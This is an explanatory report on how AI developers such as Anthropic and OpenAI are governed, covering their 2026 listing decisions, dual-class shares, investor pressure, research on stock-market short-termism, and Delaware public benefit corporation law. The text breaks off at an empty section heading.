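# Governance structures that shield AI companies from short-term market pressure while requiring disclosure

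## What private and listed companies must reveal, and who can press them

Corporate governance covers who chooses a company's leaders, whom those leaders must serve, and what the company must tell outsiders. Advanced AI may be dangerous, so outsiders have reason to want a good deal of information about the companies that build it. In the United States, the broadest legal duty to publish falls on companies that sell shares to the public. But selling shares to the public also brings in investors who may want quick returns, and their pressure might lead a developer to shorten its safety tests or release a model too early. Some AI companies have tried to resolve this conflict with unusual structures, such as a trust or nonprofit that picks the directors, founders' shares with extra votes, or a charter that commits the company to a public purpose.

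Two of the largest developers made opposite choices about going public in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, postponed its listing. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of the safety work ahead and added, "I'm happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Altman seems to assume that a private company has more room to be careful, but that depends a great deal on where the company gets its money.

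### Shares, votes and directors

A share normally carries both a vote and a claim on part of the company's profits, but a company can separate the two by issuing several classes of share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes, two of which each consist of a single share with votes and no claim on profits. Lawyers call a share "supervoting" if it has far more votes than its part in the company's capital would give it.

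Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. Shareholders also vote on most mergers and on changes to the charter, the document that sets the rights of each class of shares.

Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and most other large American companies, requires directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). A shareholder who thinks the directors broke these duties can sue, but judges seldom second-guess an honest and informed decision that turned out badly. In practice, shareholders can usually press directors more effectively by voting. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders'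 returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

### Private rounds, public offerings and what each brings to light

A young company usually raises money by selling shares privately to venture capital funds, wealthy individuals or other companies. These investors negotiate for information and often see the company's accounts under a promise of secrecy, but the public sees very little. Jia observes in *The LLM Public Offering* that the leading AI developers financed their growth almost entirely in this way, without the disclosure duties that come with registering securities.

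Some facts about a private company can become public through the reports that its listed suppliers and shareholders must file. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings with the US securities regulator that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic itself. However, a filing only had to mention Anthropic to be counted, and together the filings may not disclose as much as a set of accounts would.

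In a public offering, by contrast, the company registers its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which the company must publish before it sells the shares. As Jia explains, the form must contain the items the rules list and any other material information needed to keep those items from misleading readers. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy. SEC rules do not specifically address the risks of modern AI, so a developer's safety testing belongs in the prospectus only so far as it bears on the investment. The SEC reviews the company's disclosures but leaves buyers to judge the merits of the investment.

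Anthropic's offering shows how a company moves from confidential to public disclosure. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, with no price or number of shares. Such a draft does not commit the company to anything. OpenAI also submitted one, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) records, and then postponed its offering. A company that goes ahead must publish its drafts at least 15 days before the road show, its round of meetings with large investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, almost five months after announcing the draft. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. A day later the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic (2026)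 set the price at $83. Trading began 24 days after the prospectus became public.

From then on, the company must file an audited annual report, quarterly reports, and prompt notices of certain events, such as the departure of a chief executive.

### Publishing a lot and being exposed are separate choices

Disclosure is information that the law, a contract or a company's own promise obliges it to give outsiders. Insulation is any arrangement that stops investors from replacing directors or changing policy when they dislike the short-term results. A company can have both, either or neither, although people often assume that listed companies are always open and exposed to investor pressure, and private ones always secretive and protected from it.

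| | Exposed to investors | Shielded from investors |
|---|---|---|
| **Discloses much** | Microsoft: listed, one vote per share, no controlling holder | Anthropic: listed, but its founders can outvote the public |
| **Discloses little** | OpenAI: unlisted, and dependent on investors for new money | Midjourney: an unlisted maker of image-generation software that grew without outside investors |

OpenAI's place in the table is debatable. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* states that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, so investors cannot simply vote the directors out. OpenAI still belongs among the exposed companies because it needs cash.

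The combination of extensive disclosure and strong insulation is not unique to the AI industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Such companies file the same kinds of reports as other public companies, but their public shareholders have little power to change how they are run.

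### How investors press a company

Investors have at least six ways of making themselves felt, and most of them work on a company that has never listed.

| Channel | Before a listing | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing directors | Yes, if investors bargained for board seats or hold enough votes | Yes, unless a trust, a founder or another insider controls the elections |
| Withholding the next funding round | Yes, and often the strongest lever | Weaker while the company has cash or can borrow |
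| Selling shares | Limited, since sales usually need the company's consent | Yes, on any trading day |
| Takeover bid | Rare, since shares are hard to buy without the company's agreement | Yes, unless insiders have the votes to block it |
| Suppliers who also invest | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who hold shares | Yes: they want a chance to sell, and they can leave | Yes: the share price decides what their pay is worth |

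An investor can affect who sits on a company's board without owning a majority of its shares. In 2013 Microsoft agreed to offer a board seat to ValueAct, an investment fund that owned less than 1% of the company, because a public fight for votes would have been costly and other shareholders might have joined in. At a company with a controlling holder, such a fight usually has little chance of changing the result. In a prospectus passage quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns that holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

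Before a company lists, investors' strongest means of pressure is withholding money. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, reportedly made $22.5 billion of funding in 2025 conditional on OpenAI completing a change to its legal structure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). If the report is right, SoftBank's pressure extended to how the company itself was organised, which is about as far as investor pressure goes.

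In a milder case, OpenAI set out in September 2026 to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered these targets to at most $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Some investors cut their commitments as a deadline arrived, and OpenAI had reportedly secured about $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo.Net. Listed AI companies' shares had fallen sharply the same week. Nothing in these reports suggests that investors demanded a change of policy, so the episode is stronger evidence that OpenAI depends on its investors than that they control it. It also suggests that a fall in listed companies' share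 prices can affect an unlisted company.

Altman has said of going public that "we don't feel pressure on that." Garfinkle (2026), who quotes the remark in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, points out that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and seem far from being able to sell their shares for cash. OpenAI may still feel no pressure for a while, but investors who cannot sell have good reason to ask when they will be able to, and they can ask each time the company needs more money.

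Listing can even relieve this pressure. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private share sale alongside it, before costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's existing cash at $131 billion. A company with that much cash can do without a reluctant investor. But Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the old and new cash together. Revenue will have to cover much of that, so the company still needs to keep growing, whatever its shareholders can vote on.

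When shareholders sell to one another, no money leaves the company, but their selling can put pressure on it by lowering the share price. A low price makes issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money and may attract a takeover bid. A company's stated purpose can also lower its price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would discount Anthropic's stock because it is a public benefit corporation. Takeover bids are rare before a listing, but in February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and the board refused.

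Suppliers that invest in their customers pose a particular problem in AI because developers buy huge quantities of chips and computing power from a handful of firms. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, long OpenAI's main cloud provider, emerged from the 2025 restructuring with a 27% stake worth around $135 billion and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. The buyers in Anthropic's private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing power. Their shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. This limits their influence as shareholders but not as suppliers, since a chipmaker can delay a customer's orders without having a vote. However, a supplier with billions in a customer's stock loses money if it deprives that customer of the supplies it needs.

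Employees are investors too. Many AI researchers receive a large part of their pay in shares, and before a listing they can usually sell only when the company arranges it. Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, reported that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Once a company is listed, a fall in the share price cuts its researchers' pay, and no voting arrangement can stop them from leaving for a competitor that offers to make up the difference.

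### Three questions for any design

None of this settles whether investors actually make companies short-sighted, which economists dispute. It does give three questions to put to every structure:

1. What do outsiders learn, and can anyone compel the company to tell them?
2. Which investors can still press the company, and through which channel?
3. Who can hold its leaders to account? Accountability here means that some identified person or body has the power to question, sue, penalise or remove them.

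The last two questions are hard to separate because shareholders who can dismiss a board over one bad quarter can also dismiss it for recklessness or self-dealing. If shareholders lose that power, someone else must hold it, such as trustees, a foundation, a court or a regulator, or the company's leaders will answer to nobody. Disclosure alone does not replace that power. An ordinary shareholder in Anthropic receives a prospectus and then regular reports, and can respond to them by selling, complaining or, if there are legal grounds, suing.

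### Who controls the main developers, December 2026

Control here means the power to choose most of a company's directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust formally holds this power, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Two of the developers, Google DeepMind and xAI, are parts of larger listed groups. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and publishes no separate accounts for it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

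| Developer | Listed? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; the seven co-founders' single share has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters |
| OpenAI | No; offering expected in the first half of 2027 | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Google DeepMind | Through its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, with roughly half of Alphabet's votes between them |
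| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, through supervoting shares |
| xAI | Through its parent, SpaceX, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, through supervoting shares in SpaceX |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | Its founders and private investors, among them the chip-equipment maker ASML, which took about 11% in 2025 |

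## Does the stock market make companies short-sighted?

Short-termism means giving up a larger gain later for a smaller one now. Columbia University's *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture* (2019) notes that Joe Biden, Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, have all complained that companies feel pressure to do this. Most proposals to shield a company from its shareholders are based on the same worry. If it is mistaken, a shield does little except make the company's leaders harder to remove.

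### How investors can cause cuts without being fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) found that managers who care about the share price may cut good projects even when investors know exactly what is going on. Many economists used to dismiss this worry. They reasoned that a company that sacrifices future profit to raise this year's is worth less, and that investors who notice will pay less for its shares, so managers who care about the share price should invest well.

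In Stein's model, investors can see a company's profit but not its underlying earning power. Profit also depends on luck, and investors take a good year as a sign of more good years to come. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping spending that would have paid off later, and outsiders cannot tell this from thrift. Managers care about today's share price because they may want to sell some of their own shares, a takeover may force them to, or the company may need to issue new stock. So they skip some worthwhile spending. Investors expect this and discount every company's reported profit, even when its manager skipped nothing. Everyone would do better if managers stopped and investors trusted them, but then each manager would gain by starting again, which Stein compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

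The model also gives the size of the distortion. Let r be the yearly return that investors require, s the fraction of their shares that managers expect to sell at today's price, and a the weight, between 0 and 1, that investors put on the latest profit when they forecast later ones. Managers then turn down any hidden project that returns less than h, where

1 + h = (1 + r) / (1 − s) × (1 + s × a / r)

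If managers expect to sell nothing, h equals r and they take every project worth taking. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that r is 10%, s is 5% and a is 0.2. Then h is about 27%, so managers reject a hidden project that would return 20%, twice what investors require. If s doubles to 10%, h rises to about 47%. The model is too simple to treat these figures as forecasts, but they show how a small concern with today's price can have a large effect.

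Stein's argument applies to hidden investment. Outsiders can see a new factory, and companies must report research and development (R&D) separately in their accounts. But outsiders cannot easily see that a company has hired extra staff to keep customers loyal, or has temporarily cut prices to win market share. Stein therefore expects companies under pressure to protect plant and equipment and to cut whatever looks like an ordinary cost. This also makes short-termism hard to detect, because the spending most at risk is the hardest to identify from a company's accounts.

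The economist Michael Jensen saw the pressure as healthy. On this view, managers with too much freedom spend money on projects that suit themselves, and their complaints about impatient shareholders are self-serving. Stein replied that investors who cannot see everything will stop some good projects along with the bad ones.

### What finance chiefs admit

Accounts may not reveal cuts made to meet profit targets, so researchers have asked executives about them. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at listed American companies, and interviewed 20 in depth. If quarterly profit looked likely to miss its target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as R&D, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project even if that meant giving up a small amount of value,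 and 78% would give up some value to make profits look smoother. One executive explained that missing the target would mean losing their job.

The survey also asked executives to imagine a project that would return 16% when the company's money cost it 12%, so it was worth doing, but that would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. If the company would still just meet analysts' forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the project would make the company miss the forecast by ten cents, the chance fell to 59%. The drop was larger at technology companies, where the chance fell to about 51%, compared with 61% at the others.

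These are striking admissions, but only about one in ten of the people approached replied, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they do. It is also harder to blame the stock market when the 46 responses from private companies were much the same. Their average chance of taking the project fell from 79% to 63%, and 86% of them would cut discretionary spending. The group is small, and private companies seldom have analysts' forecasts to miss. But lenders, too, can apparently make a company watch its short-term profit. About 70% of the private executives said that meeting earnings targets helped them keep to the conditions of their loans, compared with 27% at listed companies.

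### Comparing listed and private companies

If being listed makes companies short-sighted, similar private companies should invest more. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) tested this with accounts from 2001 to 2011, pairing each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private companies' yearly additions to fixed assets equaled 6.8% of their total assets, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies. Private companies also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities, measured by sales growth.

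Listed companies might invest less for other reasons, such as lazy management, so Asker and colleagues compared industries by how sharply share prices react to earnings news. Where prices hardly react, managers gain little by cutting investment, and listed and private companies responded equally to investment opportunities. Listed companies responded less in industries where prices were more sensitive, so the gap between them and private companies was wider there. This evidence for Stein's mechanism is about as direct as a study of this kind can provide.

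But the private firms in the study were mostly small, and a separate American survey that the economists cite found that the controlling shareholder manages 83% of larger private firms. OpenAI is a different kind of private company, with outside investors and a nonprofit in control. The result also doesn't hold for the largest tenth of listed companies, which reacted to opportunities more strongly than the private ones. And the data on private companies didn't include R&D.

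The omission of R&D may explain why another study reached nearly the opposite result. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (Laura Kawano, Elena Patel and Nirupama Rao, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) used American corporate tax returns, which do record R&D. The share of investment going to R&D was 11 percentage points higher at listed companies than at comparable private ones. That share rose by an average of 17 points after a company listed, and companies that left the stock market cut it sharply. The economists do not claim that listing caused the increase, since a company may list because it is about to expand its research. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that listed companies neglect the long term across the board.

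A company can spend more on research and produce less original work. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011) studied patents rather than research budgets. Among companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, it compared 1,488 that went ahead with 323 that withdrew. The two groups had patents of similar quality in the three years before filing.

A plain comparison could still mislead, because the companies that went ahead may have had better ideas in development. Bernstein avoided this problem by using the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each filing. For example, a third of companies might list whatever happens, a third might withdraw whatever happens, and a third might list only if the market rises. Companies that filed just before a rise should then be the same mix as those that filed just before a fall, but two-thirds of them would list instead of one-third.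 If their later patents scored 10 points lower on average, the whole drop would come from the companies whose decision depended on the market, so listing would have lowered those companies' scores by an average of 30 points.

The published version of *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* estimates that listing on the stock market reduced how often other patents cited a company's own, a common measure of originality, by 40%. The 2011 draft estimated 50%. The number of patents did not change, so the companies kept inventing but chose safer projects.

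Inventors are part of the explanation. Andrews (2013), summarising the research for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that listed, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. Listed companies partly offset the loss by hiring new people and buying other firms. In the draft, purchased patents accounted for more than a fifth of their portfolios over the next five years and were better than the patents the companies produced themselves.

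Bernstein found a smaller drop at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from shareholders. This suggests that insulation would have helped, although companies that give one person both jobs may differ in other ways. Bernstein also could not rule out a competing explanation, that inventors try less hard once they have become rich and own a smaller share of the company, which giving founders extra votes would not change.

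Another limit of the method is that it measures the effect only on companies whose decision to list depended on the market. Anthropic listed two weeks after a sharp fall in AI shares, so it looks more like a company that would have listed anyway, and the 40% figure may not apply to it.

### Why sceptics doubt that the damage is large

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that some companies may behave short-sightedly but doubts that the economy as a whole suffers much. *Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe 2022) argues that a finding about one group of companies, such as those whose managers can soon cash in stock options, need not hold for the whole economy. *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe 2021) grants that American investment in equipment has fallen since the late 1970s and that companies are buying back more of their shares. But if impatient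 shareholders were to blame, research should have suffered too, and a chapter of Roe's book *Missing the Target* points out that corporate R&D has grown faster than the economy. Roe acknowledges that it remains an open question whether R&D would have grown even faster under patient owners.

Public companies have more money left to invest than the rise in buybacks suggests. Between 2007 and 2016, S&P 500 companies paid shareholders $7 trillion in buybacks and dividends, more than 96% of their net income. But companies also issue shares to raise cash, pay staff or buy other firms, as Fried and Wang (2019) point out in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*. Subtracting the value of those shares and including smaller listed companies brings net payouts down to 41% of net income. Investment rose substantially over the decade, and companies also built up cash.

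Some of the money also went to other companies. The Adam Smith Institute's *Short-termism*, citing the same researchers' figures for 2005 to 2014, reports that listed companies outside the S&P 500 took in $520 billion more from shareholders than they paid out. This is consistent with older companies returning money they cannot use and younger ones investing it. But *Financing Payouts* found that companies fund 30% of their payouts by borrowing, and the debt may restrict them later.

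Sceptics can also point to companies like Genentech, a biotechnology pioneer that had a high share price while it invested heavily and earned little. If investors cared only about current profits, they would not have funded it. Stein's explanation was that a young company's profit is a poor guide to its future, so investors put little weight on it (a is close to 0 in the formula above) and managers gain less by inflating it. The pressure builds as the business matures. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive," which is when investors begin to treat profit as a sign of the company's prospects.

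*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry 2023) comes closest to reconciling the two sides. Companies that just meet Wall Street's forecasts have slower R&D growth and less innovation afterwards, and managers who just miss the forecasts earn less. Terry built a model of the whole economy to see whether these local effects, which worry the critics, add up to much. In an earlier draft (Terry 2022), short-term pressure in the model slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers society's welfare by about 1%. It also raises the value of companies by about 1%, because it disciplines managers. Shareholders in the model therefore have good reason to want the pressure, and most of the loss falls on people who would have benefited from the research.

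Together, the studies are good evidence that earnings targets lead some companies to cut some worthwhile spending. They do not show that being publicly traded makes companies neglect research in general, and the best estimate of the total harm is modest.

### What carries over to AI developers

None of these studies covers companies whose products might be dangerous, which matters especially for Roe's argument. If one company passes up a good investment, another can often make it instead, so short-sightedness at individual companies may do little harm to the economy as a whole. Safety work is different, because one company's careful testing does not undo the harm from a model that a rival released too soon. Someone designing governance for a single AI developer therefore has reason to take the findings about individual companies seriously, even if Roe is right about the wider economy.

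So far, investors have shown little sign of wanting AI developers to spend less. Anthropic's shares sold above the expected range despite its huge commitments to buy computing power. But OpenAI's difficult funding round shows that there are limits to what investors will fund.

That patience may not last. If Stein is right, investors tolerate heavy spending partly because they can learn so little from an AI developer's current profit. Once its revenue is steady enough to support forecasts, they will give more weight to each quarter's results, and managers will gain more from reporting good ones. So a calm first year on the stock market would be weak evidence that a company can do without protection.

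Safety work looks especially exposed to short-term pressure. Investors can count data centres, and for now seem to favour them, but they can't easily tell how many people are looking for dangerous behaviour in the next model, or how long those people have been given. If a developer reports this work under general research costs, it could cut the work without outsiders noticing, and profits would look better for a while. This is an inference from Stein's model, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

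Stein suggests that managers may have less reason to sacrifice research spending if investors can see it separately, but one of Stein's own examples points the other way. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, funded more than a dozen small technology firms from 1980 on, and at first their losses did not appear in its income statement. After accounting rules changed in 1985, the losses counted against its reported profit and were listed separately. The company's new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing. A single company proves little, but the case suggests that publishing the cost of safety work may backfire if investors see the cost and cannot judge the benefit.

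The simplest remedy may be to make executives hold their shares for longer, which doesn't require changing voting rights. Asker and colleagues review a study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, which found that managers tend to cut investment, R&D and advertising when they will soon be able to sell shares they received as pay. A large cash reserve also helps, since managers in Stein's model worry about the share price partly because they may have to issue stock.

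### Patient investors may still want a race

A developer might also cut its safety tests short because a rival is about to release a better model. This pressure differs from impatience for profit, though people often confuse the two. A developer in a race may lose money for years and still feel unable to accept a three-month delay.

Patient investors can even make the race between AI companies worse. Suppose a three-month delay would send some customers to a rival for good, costing the company $1 billion a year for ten years. An investor who cares only about this year would count a loss of $1 billion, while one who cares about the whole decade would count up to $10 billion and have more reason to object to the delay. A patient investor will also worry more about an accident that could ruin the company later. But that worry covers only the damage to the company, and a serious accident with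 advanced AI could do most of its harm to other people. Terry's model has the same gap between shareholders' interests and everyone else's.

Google's response to ChatGPT shows that a company can start racing its competitors even when it is strongly protected from its shareholders. The founders' votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, left outside investors little power to make the company move faster. Yet in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February with an advertisement that contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The stock market may well have added to the alarm, but OpenAI, which set it off by releasing ChatGPT, had no public shareholders.

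The remedies differ as well:

| Pressure | What a developer might do | What could reduce the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience for profit | Cut safety staff to improve the quarter's results | Insulation from shareholders; executive pay in shares that take years to sell |
| Need for new money | Release a model early to show growth before a funding round | A cash reserve; smaller spending commitments |
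| Racing against rivals | Release before finishing its tests because a competitor is about to | Rules or agreements that bind competitors too |

Insulation still has some value in a race, because leaders who want to slow down can do it without losing their jobs. But it also protects leaders who are determined to win, and shareholders who fear a disaster then have no way to stop them.

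## Writing a public purpose into the charter

The mildest way to protect a company from its investors is to change what its directors are supposed to pursue while leaving the investors' voting rights intact. Delaware has let companies do this since 2013 by becoming public benefit corporations. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have both taken this form, as have much smaller companies, including an insurer and an eyeglass maker.

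### What the Delaware statute requires

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections, 361 to 368. Ordinary corporate law applies wherever these sections don't change it.

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects. No official has to approve the purpose, and the law sets no minimum for how much good the company must do.

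Section 365(a) requires the board to balance three interests: shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the charter. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so a board may meet the requirement whether it favours profit nearly always or seldom.

**The protection for directors (section 365(b) and (c)).** Directors meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision fails that last condition only if every sensible person would reject it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. A failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware lets a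 charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so directors who balance badly will rarely owe damages, though a court might still block their decision.

Under section 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the results. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

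**The right to sue (section 367).** Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Listing makes the duty much easier to enforce, because shareholders of a listed company need only $2 million of stock if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which one wealthy person could hold. OpenAI is unlisted, so at the $1.25 trillion valuation it sought this autumn, plaintiffs would need about $25 billion of stock.

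The public cannot enforce the board's duty to balance interests. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI model could still sue under other laws, but not on the ground that the board had balanced interests badly. If Anthropic neglected the long-term interests of humanity, a member of the public would have to buy the 24,100 shares needed to sue over it.

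### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors could cite these words to hold a model back for a year, or to release it quickly on the ground that humanity is better off with a careful company in the lead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the founders believe Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who shares that belief can defend most profitable decisions as serving the mission.

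Anthropic also changed the wording in later versions of its charter, replacing the 2021 phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" with a reference to humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found the change in documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state.

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reworded its mission six times in nine annual tax filings and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form.

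On its own, this purpose would leave directors at least as free as Anthropic's does. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a further rule before they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

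Suppose a three-month delay would cost either company $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk that criminals misuse a new model. Anthropic's directors may weigh the $2 billion against the lower risk and decide either way. OpenAI's directors must ignore the loss to shareholders. They could still consider the lost revenue to the extent that they believe it would help a less careful rival and so damage the mission.

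The rule also depends on what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had urged OpenAI to define safe AGI and a benefit to all of humanity in the new charter. OpenAI kept its existing mission in the restructuring instead.

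### A takeover bid in each kind of company

The two kinds of company differ most when someone offers to buy them. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Twitter in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). In April 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share, 38% above the price before his stake became public. Gadinis asks us to imagine that Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square.

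An ordinary board can refuse a bid, but it has to justify the refusal in terms of shareholders' interests. In 2011 a Delaware judge let the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, hold off a high cash offer because they reasonably believed that the company was worth more. A year earlier, the same judge had ruled that Craigslist's directors could not use a takeover defence merely to preserve the site's public-service culture. Gadinis says that Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties. That may be slightly too strong, since the board could have tried to show that the company was worth more in the long run, though it could not have refused simply because it distrusted Musk.

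An ordinary board has even less freedom once it decides to sell control for cash, because the 1986 *Revlon* ruling requires it to seek the best price reasonably available. If a buyer the directors trusted had offered $50 a share, they would still have had to prefer Musk's $54.20.

The board of a public benefit corporation could weigh the price against the harm it expected to users and public debate. The choice would have been hard because Musk's premium was worth more than $11 billion to shareholders, but the board could lawfully have accepted the offer or kept the company independent. If an unhappy shareholder had sued, the directors could have relied on the protection in section 365(b).

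The board could also have accepted Musk's money, and Twitter's users could not have challenged the sale. The form does not stop shareholders from electing directors who will sell, and even shareholders who dislike the buyer may do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains the reason, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales identified. Someone with 100 Twitter shares would have given up about $1,500 by refusing to sell, with almost no chance of changing the outcome. For a board's refusal to last, the company also needs a way of electing directors that a bidder cannot easily control.

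### The first court ruling

Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on 29 July 2026. No Delaware court had ruled on them in the previous 13 years. The fullest account is Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026).

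MPower Financing, which makes loans to students, was running short of cash in early 2025. Two funds that already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock agreed to lend it roughly $28 million more. In return, they could convert their debt into shares and choose most of the board. Full conversion would cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three directors approved the deal without a shareholder vote, and some of the other shareholders sued.

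The court held that the directors had no duty to get the best price in the sale. Directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis 2026), but the statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. The court left open whether judges should review such a sale more closely than everyday decisions, perhaps by asking whether the balance fell within a reasonable range.

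The court didn't need to settle that question because the plaintiffs could not get past section 365(b). They had complained only that the directors should have searched harder for a better price, but to show that the directors were uninformed, they needed facts about all three interests. They argued too late, and without supporting facts, that no balancing had taken place. The court took the test of sound judgment to be whether the company had received essentially nothing in return. MPower had received a loan it needed, so the court dismissed the case, including the claim against the two funds.

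*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, concludes that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". That supports the Twitter example. But MPower's directors had handed control to creditors in an emergency, not turned down money for the public's sake. The deal may well have been the best available, since the committee had independent advisers and looked for alternatives. Still, the protection that would help a board refuse a dangerous buyer also made it harder for shareholders to question a sale to insiders. Delaware's supreme court could also take a different view.

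### What benefit corporations have done so far

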